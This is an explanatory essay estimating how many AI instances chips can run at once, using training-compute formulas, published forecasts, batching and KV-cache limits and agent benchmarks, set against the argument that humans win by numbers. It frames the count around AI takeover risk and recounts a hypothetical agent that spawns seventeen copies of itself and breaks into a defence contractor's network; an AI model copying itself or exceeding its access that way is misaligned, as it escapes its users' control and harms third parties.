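# How many AI instances can run at once, and what the number does to arguments from human numbers

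## What is being counted and the argument it bears on

The world held about 8.2 billion people in July 2026, according to a projection in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). There were only a few leading AI models that year, but counting models understates how many AIs can run at once, because one model can run as many copies, each on a different task. The number of copies depends mostly on how many computer chips are available to run them. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of work at the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of copies of today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion copies of a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

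Those numbers matter to whether AI could outdo people at their work or overpower them. The Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* concerns the second danger, that AI systems with aims of their own might disempower humans entirely. An obvious objection is that there are a great many humans, but its strength depends on what one counts on the AI side.

### Models, instances and agents

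An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Developers find good values for the weights through training, in which they feed the program billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

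Inference means running a trained model. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The chips make one pass through the model for every token they produce, so a 300-word reply takes about 400 passes.

Training an AI model produces a file that whoever holds it can copy. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, reports that one such file, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.7 trillion parameters and takes up 893 gigabytes. Copying it over a ten-gigabit connection takes about twelve minutes, and the copy includes everything the original learned, whereas raising and educating a second human accountant takes some twenty years.

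The expense is in running the copy. The weights have to sit in the memory of working chips, and every token uses some of the chips' time. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* compares the tens of thousands of GPUs (the usual AI chips) that commonly train a frontier model with the few dozen that run one instance of it.

"Instance" is ambiguous, however. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of an AI system might count as a mind, distinguishes physical instances from virtual ones. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model over some period. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. The number of machines can therefore differ from the number of conversations. Epoch's few dozen GPUs, which make up something like a physical instance, can serve many conversations at once, and a single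 conversation can run one step in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California.

The virtual instance is the useful unit for counting labour. An instance, or copy, is one running session of a trained model, with its own context and task. Sessions that share a chip also share the weights loaded on it, but each has its own KV cache, the stored record of what that session has read and written so far. For every token, the model computes "keys", which index the information at that point in the text, and "values", which hold it. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find the relevant values from earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model that is small by current standards, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links back to earlier text by the 101st token (8 in each of 80 layers for each of 100 earlier positions). The cache takes up chip memory and grows as the session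 goes on, so each extra session needs more memory even when the weights are already loaded.

An agent is an instance that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Agents make the count of instances look like a count of workers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects the computers used to train a model to be able to run millions of instances of it, each free to act on an unrelated task. He has called this prospect a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

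A million copies of an AI may not be a million separate AIs or minds. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household that lets an AI agent speed up its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, and some months later the FBI arrives because something in the group has been using a defence contractor's network. The group could be counted as one AI or as eighteen. The article is about legal liability, and for that purpose neither the chips nor the model settles the count, since copies of one model may pursue the same goal or work against each other. Philosophers who look for minds in these systems face the same difficulty, and Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct answer.

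Labour is easier to count than minds or defendants. Eighteen sessions can complete eighteen separate tasks, whether or not a court would count them as one AI. But when all eighteen work on the same question, the fact that they are identical copies affects how much the eighteenth adds.

### The basic formula

Every estimate of how many instances could run at once has the same skeleton:

**number of instances = available computing capacity ÷ capacity one instance needs**

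Both quantities must be in the same unit, whether calculations per second, memory or tokens per second. Estimating them is harder than dividing one by the other.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This unit converts a mix of chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Only part of that capacity is available for running models, known as inference, because training and experiments use the rest. For an earlier point in 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that about 44 percent of OpenAI's chips, some 480,000 H100-equivalents out of 1.1 million, went to inference. Dividing the total capacity by the compute one instance needs therefore assumes that the company stops training.

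The capacity one instance needs also varies with the model, the length of the session and the speed users expect. A count of agents per chip is close to meaningless without a specified speed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis holds speed constant in its AA-AgentPerf test, which sets a target for DeepSeek V4 Pro of 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second per agent and then measures how many agents a system can sustain at that target.

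If the model and speed stay fixed, doubling the number of chips doubles the number of copies that can run, so the number of copies can grow much faster than the human population. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew roughly seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, while the U.S. Census Bureau projects that the world population will reach 9 billion by 2039 and peak at 10.6 billion in 2092. Any claim that people outnumber AIs, or the reverse, should therefore give a date. Extra chips can also be used to train a better model that gets more done per unit of inference, which is why Epoch AI argues that doubling the stock of chips can more than double output.

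The formula gives the number of instances that *could* run, but it doesn't cover whether anyone will have work for them. Li and Bye treat that question as the main uncertainty for the companies buying the chips.

### Four numbers from the same chips

People who quote a number of AI workers may mean sessions running at once, tokens produced per day, human-equivalent workers, or independent contributors. These counts can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical firm owns 1,000 chips, each serving 50 instances of one model, and each instance produces 20 tokens a second, day and night.

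| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions running at once | 1,000 chips × 50 instances | 50,000 |
| Tokens produced per day | 50,000 instances × 20 tokens × 86,400 seconds | 86.4 billion |
| Human-equivalent workers | 86.4 billion tokens ÷ 4 million tokens for one person's day of bookkeeping | 21,600 |
| Independent contributors | 50,000 forecasts of one harvest, with a correlation of 0.05 between any two instances' errors | about 20 |

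The number of sessions measures how many tasks the firm can work on at once, but not how fast each one progresses. The daily token total reflects speed, but a wordy model produces more tokens than a terse one without getting more done.

A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does what one full-time person does on a stated set of tasks, so the number of such workers depends mostly on which tasks are stated. If the firm switches from bookkeeping to work that takes the model 40 million tokens per human working day, the same chips do the work of 2,160 people, and if it switches to work the model cannot do at all, they replace nobody.

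Real estimates vary just as widely. Epoch AI started from about 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model. It divided that total by the roughly 240,000 tokens a person might "think" in an eight-hour day and got 80 million workers. When it instead used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take humans a known amount of time, it got between 2.4 million and 24 million. An older method, which divides the company's computing power by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gave about 100,000. The highest estimate is 800 times the lowest, for the same company in the same year, and nearly all of the gap comes from how a worker is defined.

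The number of independent contributors matters only when many answers are combined into one. Suppose the firm asks all 50,000 instances to forecast next year's wheat harvest and averages the results. Averaging largely cancels independent errors. But the instances share their weights, so a mistaken belief about wheat left by training will appear in many of the forecasts, and averaging won't remove it. If the correlation between errors is 0.05, the average of 50,000 forecasts is about as accurate as the average of 20 equally good forecasts with independent errors, so the group's effective number is about 20. Another 50,000 instances would barely improve the accuracy, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

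The firm still completes fifty thousand separate sets of accounts, however alike its instances are, but a flaw in the model may cause the same mistake in every set.

### The argument from human numbers

The web page *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* poses the argument as a layperson's question, and gives the reason in the rest of its title: "because there are more of us". Other versions lean on humanity's collective knowledge, or on its many separate efforts, more than on the bare headcount. Stripped down, they run as follows:

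1. A side with more contributors, or with more varied and more widely spread ones, tends to do better than a side with fewer.
2. People number in the billions, and AI systems are few.
3. People therefore hold an advantage over AI, which protects them in a conflict or keeps them ahead in their work.

The second premise mixes units, because "billions" counts individual people while "few" counts models. A model is a type, and its instances do the work. Someone who counts all the instances of a model as one worker should, by the same reasoning, count humanity as one species.

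A fair comparison must therefore count the same thing for people and AI instances, and apply any discount to both. If the human total is 8.2 billion people, including infants and people who are asleep, the AI total should be the number of sessions running at once. If the human total is hours of work, the AI total must be hours too. Li and Bye make that conversion. A week has 168 hours and a full-time working week about 40, so 1.9 billion agents that never stop would work as many hours as roughly 8 billion full-time workers. If the comparison is about getting particular tasks done, both totals should include only those who can do them. For repairing a compiler, that excludes most people and every instance of a model that can't do the job.

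The rule also applies to claims that exaggerate in AI's favor. It would be a mistake to compare 1.9 billion sessions with the world's population and conclude that AI and humans are nearly even, because equal hours do not mean equal work. Li and Bye point out that their comparison covers only working hours and that the quality of agents' output varies.

A defender of the argument might answer that copies of one model are the same contributor repeated, whereas people differ. This objection is strong where a group pools its judgements, and much weaker where the work divides into separate jobs. But if shared errors make the number of copies count for less, they do the same to the number of people, who read the same textbooks, follow the same news and copy one another's opinions. If the correlation between any two people's errors were as low as 0.01 (an invented figure), the average judgement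 of all 8.2 billion would be about as accurate as that of 100 people who erred independently.

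## Estimating copies from the computers that trained the model

AI companies rarely publish how many chips they own or how much computing one copy of a model needs. The first attempts to count copies therefore started from the training run, whose size outsiders can estimate. A company that has just trained a model has at least the chips used for training, which can run the model once training ends. The method estimates how many copies could run on those chips alone.

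### Why the size of the model cancels out

Engineers measure computing work in operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. To produce one token, a model uses each of its N parameters about once, in one multiplication and one addition, so it needs about 2 × N operations per token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number used.

Training takes more operations per token. The program makes a prediction, which takes the same 2 × N operations, and then calculates how to change every parameter to improve that prediction, which takes about 4 × N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

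If the training lasted T seconds, the chips carried out 6 × N × D ÷ T operations a second. A copy that produces r tokens a second needs 2 × N × r. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of copies:

**copies = (6 × N × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × N × r) = 3 × D ÷ (T × r)**

The estimated number of copies depends only on how much text the model trained on, how long the training lasted and how fast each copy works. The number of parameters cancels out, because a model twice the size takes twice as many chips to train in the same time, and each copy also takes twice as much computing to run.

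### 300,000 copies of GPT-4

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known result of this kind in the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), a podcast interview. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4, its leading model at the time, so Davidson began with an outside estimate that training it took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. He then applied a rule known as Chinchilla scaling, which holds that a developer with a fixed amount of computing does best with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. That implies about 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. He assumed that training lasted about 10 million seconds, or just under four months, and that each copy would produce 10 tokens a second, a generous allowance for everything one person says, writes and thinks. The formula then gives:

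3 × 10 trillion ÷ (10 million × 10) = 300,000 copies

The inputs are rough. Davidson's more detailed calculation uses 1.5 operations per parameter instead of 2, adds a factor of 1.5 that raises the compute needed for training but not for running copies, and gives about 424,000 copies. In the interview he spoke of ten *words* a second, which is about 13 tokens and would lower the simpler calculation's count to 225,000.

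The guess about GPT-4's size also matters, even though N cancels in the formula, because Davidson worked out the amount of training text from the total number of training operations. If GPT-4 used twice as many parameters per token as he inferred, the same total would imply half as much text and half as many copies.

For later models, Davidson assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text of the one before. Training then takes a hundred times as much computing, but running each copy takes only ten times as much. The number of copies therefore rises tenfold per generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

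### Forecasts for more capable systems

Holden Karnofsky made a similar calculation in 2022 for AI that could do most of what a skilled person does at a computer, in the Cold Takes post on whether AI could defeat humanity. He supposed that such a system would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train and need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run, a figure adapted from a report that used the human brain as a yardstick. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky described this as several hundred million copies running for about a year each, which he compared to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

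His result is a quantity of work, and converting it to a number of simultaneous copies requires knowing how long the training run took. If training took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took four months, the company must have had three times as many chips, which could run about a billion.

Karnofsky also assumed that each copy would take little computing to run. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model that took 10³⁰ operations to train would have about 90 trillion parameters, and running it at ten tokens a second would take 18 times as much computing as he allowed. That reduces his estimate from a billion copies to about 55 million.

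In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast that AI could do the work of AI researchers by the end of 2027. He estimates in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the chips of that time could run perhaps 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents" day and night. He assumes people think at about 100 tokens a minute, one sixth of Davidson's rate. He also expects the chips used for running models to far outnumber those in the training clusters, and the cost per token to stay about the same as models improve. He bases the last assumption on GPT-4, which when he wrote cost less per token than GPT-3 had at release, despite being much stronger.

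Dario Amodei's forecast of millions of instances is less specific. He made it in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, tied it to the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027, and kept both the number and the date in a January 2026 essay. He gave little of the arithmetic. By the formula, running a million copies at ten tokens a second after a training run of 10 million seconds requires a model trained on about 33 trillion tokens, roughly three times what Davidson inferred for GPT-4. The later essay also compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, as Fortune (2026) reported, but that number is meant to illustrate the danger, not to estimate how many copies the chips could run.

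Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very fast AI progress called *AI 2027*, started from a company's whole stock of chips. He projected that the leading AI company would use 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027, and divided them by purpose:

| Use | Share of the company's computing |
|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% |
| Generating training data | 22% |
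| Training runs | 20% |
| Serving customers | 13% |
| Running AI researchers | 6% |
| Monitoring | 4% |

Dean's summary gives about a million copies of the AI researcher by the end of 2027, though his detailed table has 600,000 for the last quarter. Both figures are for the 6 percent share. He kept that share small because additional AI researchers would soon run short of chips for their experiments. His million is therefore the number of researchers the company would *choose* to run, and it could run many more if it stopped doing other things.

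### The same forecasts in tokens per second

These forecasts differ less than their counts do, because each forecaster assumes a different output per copy or worker. Multiplying each count by the assumed speed puts the forecasts in a common unit.

| Forecast | Number | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 300,000 copies | 10 | 3 million |
| Davidson, GPT-6 | 30 million copies | 10 | 300 million |
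| Situational Awareness, 2027 | 100 million human-equivalents | 1.7 | 167 million |
| Dean, last quarter of 2027 | 600,000 copies | 430 | 258 million |

Aschenbrenner's 100 million workers would produce less text per second than Dean's 600,000 copies. (Karnofsky and Amodei are missing from the table because neither expressed the speed of a copy in tokens.)

The last three totals are close partly by luck, since they assume very different models and chips. Davidson's GPT-6 would have about 50 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-4, and would run on the chips that trained it. Dean's total comes from 6 percent of one company's computing power, mostly in chips designed for inference. It also depends on AI researchers finding ways to shrink the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion within the year.

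### Why the estimates differ by orders of magnitude

The assumption that matters most is what happens to the cost of producing a token as models improve. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* put the largest training run that a network of US data centres could power at between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ operations. Consider a run of 2 × 10²⁹, in the middle of that range, lasting 100 days. The machine that does it carries out about 2.3 × 10²² operations a second. With copies that produce ten tokens a second, it could run any of the following numbers:

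| Cost of producing a token | Operations per token | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with total training computing, starting from GPT-3 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |
| Rises with model size, at 20 training tokens per parameter | 8.2 × 10¹³ | 28 million |
| Stays at Davidson's figure for GPT-4 | 10¹² | 2.3 billion |

The highest count is more than 200,000 times the lowest, for the same machine. The lowest is hard to defend because it in effect assumes that developers put all their extra computing into larger models and never train on more text than the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3. The middle row uses Davidson's assumption. The highest count follows from Aschenbrenner's, which requires better algorithms to cancel an eighty-fold rise in the computing needed for each token.

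Two rougher estimates give figures close to the middle row. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common guess for the human brain, the machine could run 23 million copies. The second estimate uses the number of chips, and Epoch AI expected that manufacturers could probably supply 100 million H100-equivalents for such a run. If one H100 produces about 256 tokens a second with GPT-4, it would produce about 2.6 with a model a hundred times larger, so 100 million could run about 26 million copies at 10 tokens a second each.

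For a given amount of training computation, halving the training time doubles the number of copies the chips can run. Had OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the same text in 30 days, it would have needed nearly four times as many chips, and those chips could have run about 1.2 million copies instead of 300,000. A forecaster who knows only the total number of training operations has to guess how long training took, as in Karnofsky's case.

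The number of copies also depends on what share of its chips the company uses to run them. Dean estimated that OpenAI used about 40 percent of its computing on training runs in 2024. If a company like this can run 300,000 copies on its training chips, it can run 750,000 on all its chips and 45,000 on 6 percent of them.

### Where the method breaks

The formula treats a chip as equally efficient at training and running a model, which it usually isn't. Dean assumes that chips reach 30 to 40 percent of their maximum rate of calculation in training, but only about 10 percent when serving customers. With rates of 40 and 10 percent, Davidson's estimate of 300,000 copies falls to 75,000.

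The gap arises because the text already exists during training, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once, whereas a running copy must finish each token before starting the next. When running a copy, the chips spend much of their time reading the weights and the KV cache from memory while their arithmetic units sit idle. Serving many sessions together recovers part of this lost capacity, until their caches fill the memory.

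The estimate also assumes that a company has no more chips for running a model than it used to train it, which could instead make the count too low. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, gives a reason to expect more chips. When a new generation of chips comes out, the first batch is too small to serve a flagship model to all of a company's users. The company can still use that batch to train its next model, then serve the model on the same kind of chip once most of the order has arrived.

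A company could also rent chips from others. Karnofsky treats his several hundred million copies as a starting point because copies that can do paid work can earn the money to rent more hardware, and he thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

Competition for chips between AI companies limits how many copies any one company can run, but it does much less to limit the total. If two companies with equally capable models bid for a data centre, the data centre will run AI workers whichever company wins. A government could hold down the total by confining the model to government-controlled hardware, and then the training chips would again be a sensible basis for the count.

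The formula also applies less well now that training has changed. It describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Dean expected later stages to take half of all training computing in 2025 and at least 90 percent in 2027. Much of that is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, so part of the training takes 2 × N operations per token instead of 6 × N. Dividing a machine's capacity by what one copy needs still works, but the shortcut based on the amount of training text does not.

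### How the forecasts have held up

Prices have moved against Davidson's assumption that each generation would cost ten times as much to run. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, processing a million tokens cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5. Prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper chips, so they are an imperfect guide to the computing involved. Still, it is hard to square an eleven-fold fall in price with a tenfold rise in operations per token. Aschenbrenner's assumption of a flat cost was closer, and even that looks too cautious for this pair of models. (GPT-5 often produces a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, so the cost of a finished task has fallen by less.)

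The number of copies also exceeds Davidson's extrapolation. Epoch AI's estimate of about 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5 in 2025 equals 220 million tokens a second. At Davidson's figure of ten tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 22 million copies, compared with the 3 million he expected. Part of the difference comes from using less compute per token, and part from counting all the chips OpenAI used for inference instead of the training cluster.

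By the same measure, one company had passed the 167 million tokens a second implied by Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027, two years early. It had also passed the "millions of instances" that Amodei expected by about the same date. But both men were describing systems far more capable than GPT-5. Aschenbrenner expected AI researchers that could run the whole research process themselves, and Amodei expected geniuses.

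Dean's projection of chips has been accurate so far. For July 2025 to February 2026, he projected that the leading company would have 9 percent of a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Dean's estimates of the number of copies are all for 2027, and they depend much more on how quickly AI research speeds up than on how many chips there are.

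In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review on a personal blog, Dubach (2026) checked Aschenbrenner's wider forecasts in May 2026. He found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained supporting evidence or remained on course, while most of the political proposals had not happened. Karnofsky's case is the furthest from being tested, although the 10³⁰ operations he expected around 2036 are within the range Epoch AI thought possible by 2030.

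How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on which people the copies are compared with. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, says that AI companies could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI that can do research as well as a top human scientist. He says that today there may be only "double digits" of top human researchers behind the biggest advances in AI. Even the implausibly low count of 10,000 copies that good would outnumber those researchers by more than a hundred to one. That 2030 machine could run anywhere near as many copies as there are people in the world, 8.2 billion, only under the assumption of a flat cost per token, which gives 2.3 billion copies.

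## How many agents one chip can serve at once

Dividing a machine's arithmetic speed by what one copy needs can overestimate how many copies it can run, because chips running a model spend much of their time reading memory. Tracing a request through one machine gives a better estimate. The limits on the number of sessions are the memory that holds their KV caches and the slowest speed their users will accept.

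### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent sends a model an 8,000-token prompt and gets back a 1,000-token reply. The chips begin with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once, as it does with text in training. The chips store the resulting keys and values in the session's KV cache.

In the next stage, decoding, the model writes its reply one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the model's weights and the session's whole KV cache from memory, do the arithmetic, and add the new token's keys and values to the cache.

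An agent goes through both stages many times. It writes a command, a tool runs it, and the output becomes the next part of the prompt. If the session's cache is still in memory, the chips need to prefill only the new part.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses a simple rule to estimate how long each stage takes:

**time for a stage = the larger of computing time and data-moving time**

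The total time is less than the sum of the two times, because the chips can compute and move data simultaneously. For example, they can load the weights of the model's next layer while they work on the current one.

Epoch AI applies the rule to Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, because each token passes through a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The machine is a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips:

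| GB200 NVL72 rack | |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 13.4 terabytes |
| Speed of reading that memory | 576 terabytes a second |
| Peak arithmetic speed (4-bit numbers) | 720 quadrillion operations a second |

This rack can carry out 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Decoding for a single session uses about 4 operations per byte of weights, since a byte holds two parameters and each parameter takes part in two operations. The arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

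During prefill, the chips use each weight they read on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes longer than reading. One 8,000-token prompt needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic, and reading all the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds. Processing ten such prompts together takes about 10 milliseconds of arithmetic but hardly any more reading.

### Why sessions run in batches

To avoid wasting so much arithmetic capacity in decoding, companies serve many sessions together in a batch. The chips read the weights once and use them to produce the next token for every session. Reading all of Kimi's weights takes 868 microseconds, whether 200 sessions share the cost or 2,000. (With fewer than about 100 sessions, the chips can skip some experts that no token needs.)

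Each session still has its own KV cache, which the chips must read separately. Kimi's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for the 8,000-token prompt, and reading it adds about half a microsecond per session to every pass. The cache is compact because Kimi stores compressed keys and values, though using them takes three to four times as much arithmetic. Llama 3 70B, with a fourteenth as many parameters, would need about 164 kilobytes per token at the same precision.

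Engineers have other ways to use the idle capacity. In chunked prefill, the chips process new prompts on the arithmetic units that decoding leaves free. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass, so correct predictions yield several tokens for one reading of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that good versions of speculative decoding triple decoding speed but raise total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because they don't speed up prefill.

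With chunked prefill, a batch of B sessions, each with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, takes the larger of these two times:

- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
- reading and writing memory: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The two are equal at 869 sessions. Up to that point, each added session raises the rack's total output. Beyond it, total output stays flat and each new session slows all the others.

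### The two ceilings

After loading 500 gigabytes of weights, the rack has 12.9 terabytes of memory left for caches. Each session's cache reaches 9,000 tokens, or about 315 megabytes, by the end of the reply, so memory limits the rack to about 41,000 sessions at once.

The speed ceiling depends on the slowest output users will accept. Epoch AI sets the minimum at 35 tokens a second, close to what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered in May 2026. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes 28.6 seconds. Each session needs 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the rack can serve about 19,000 sessions in that time.

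| Sessions in the batch | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 (arithmetic becomes the limit) | 767 | 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 133 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 (speed ceiling) | 35 | 667,000 |
| 41,000 (memory ceiling) | 16 | 667,000 |

The lower ceiling sets the rack's capacity at 19,000 sessions, or about 265 per chip. A company whose users would accept 16 tokens a second could serve more than twice as many.

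Real racks do worse than this. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, chips reached 65 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their advertised memory speed, and each pass took an extra 5 milliseconds. That lowers the rack's output to about 400,000 tokens a second, enough for about 11,400 sessions at 35 tokens a second, or 160 per chip.

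The delay matters most for a single very fast session. At 5 milliseconds a pass, the rack can make at most 200 passes a second, so it can't reach the speeds at the top of the table without speculative decoding. According to *InferenceX Articles* by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the memory speed of an Nvidia B200 would allow 3,047 tokens a second for one user in the case it examines. Chips normally run far below that speed because starting and synchronising many small programs takes time. SemiAnalysis adds that memory speed has risen two- to threefold with each generation of chips, while the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved.

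Measurements show the same trade-off between the number of requests served at once and the speed of each. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark, for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the GB300. With five requests at once, the system produced 161 tokens a second for each. With 1,536 requests, it produced only 32 tokens a second for each, but its total output per second was 61 times as high. Nine in ten requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds in the first case and within 9.2 seconds in the second.

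### Longer contexts mean fewer sessions

Agents tend to have much longer contexts than chatbots, since they accumulate files, commands and error messages as they work. Epoch AI repeated its calculation with prompts of 25,000 and 128,000 tokens, this time for all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Dividing its totals by those 3.4 million chips gives the average for one chip:

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second per chip | Sessions per chip at 35 tokens a second |
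|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 168 |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 50 |
| 128,000 | 150 | 4 |

Making the prompt 16 times longer cuts the number of sessions by a factor of 40. The number falls by more than a factor of 16 because a longer prompt has more tokens, and processing each one involves more earlier tokens.

But the table's figures apply only if the chips process every prompt from scratch. An agent's next request repeats nearly everything in its last one, so a system that keeps the cache can avoid most of this work. If prefill then becomes negligible, memory sets the limit. At the advertised memory speed, reading all 13.4 terabytes of a full GB200 rack takes 23 milliseconds, so each session can get about 43 tokens a second without speculative decoding. That holds for any context length, because longer contexts mean fewer sessions in the same memory. Memory capacity therefore determines the number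 of sessions unless users want more than 43 tokens a second, in which case the company must leave some of the memory empty.

A 128,000-token session with Kimi needs a cache of about 4.5 gigabytes. The rack's memory holds about 2,900 of these caches, or 40 per chip, compared with 4 per chip when the rack processes every prompt from scratch. The figure of 40 is optimistic because it assumes the advertised memory speed, but the count still depends heavily on whether the rack keeps a session's cache between requests.

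### What AgentPerf measured

The 2026 benchmarks for agents test this reuse directly. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, June 2026) gives the first counts for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each simulated agent replays a recorded session of up to 200 turns in which a real agent fixed problems in public code. Prompts run from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of 27,000. The benchmark doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the most agents the system can sustain. The lowest of the three speed targets requires that three quarters of requests get at least 20 tokens a second and that 95 percent receive their first token within 10 seconds.

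The best-known results come from a technical post by Nvidia, which gives 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200, a chip from an earlier generation. The post compares the two chips as of launch day, so the figures appear to belong to the first round of tests. Other figures from that round look different. Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, gives the GB300 half as many agents again per megawatt:

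| Chip | Speed target (tokens per second) | Agents per chip | Agents per megawatt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 30 | 57.5 | 61,400 | Nvidia |
| H200 | 30 | 1.4 | 2,600 | Nvidia |
| GB300 | 20 | not given | 91,507 | Callahan |
| AMD MI355X | 20 | not given | 3,551 | Callahan |

The speed target probably explains the difference. Nvidia's post labels its figures as results for 30 tokens a second and lists targets of 30, 100 and 300, whereas Artificial Analysis lists 20, 60 and 180. Multiplying agents by speed gives 1.84 million tokens a second per megawatt from Nvidia's GB300 figure and 1.83 million from Callahan's. At 20 tokens a second instead of 30, the same total output serves about 86 agents per GB300. The 57.5 figure therefore probably applies to 30 tokens a second, which is not one of the benchmark's published targets.

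The 41-fold gap between the two chips is much larger than the difference in their arithmetic speed, and memory explains a good part of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take up nearly 0.9 terabytes. An eight-chip H200 server has about 1.1 terabytes, so the weights leave about 29 gigabytes per chip for caches. On a GB300 rack, which has 20.7 terabytes, they leave about 275 gigabytes per chip, more than nine times as much.

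Tuning also favoured the newer GB300. Nvidia submitted that chip's configuration, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and the AMD chip and warned that both might have more room for improvement. The megawatt figures count only the power drawn by the chips and their memory. A data centre also has to power ordinary processors, networking and cooling, so each megawatt it uses would serve fewer agents.

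Epoch AI calculated 50 sessions per chip for 25,000-token prompts at 35 tokens a second, close to AgentPerf's result. But DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than Kimi K2.6, which lowers the count, and AgentPerf allows systems to reuse caches, which raises it. The agreement therefore supports only a rough figure of tens of sessions per chip for this kind of work.

The current *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* from Artificial Analysis now reports a curve of total throughput against speed as its main result, instead of the earlier count of agents at fixed targets. The throughput includes prompt tokens read from the cache, so dividing it by an agent's writing speed would greatly overstate the number of agents.

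### AgentX and the cost of keeping caches

In August, SemiAnalysis released a more demanding benchmark, described in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). It has contexts of up to a million tokens and was run on more than 1,000 chips of many types. It draws on sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, agreed to share. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the published data leave out the prompts and code but keep each request's length, timing and text overlap with earlier requests, as well as the points where an agent starts helper agents.

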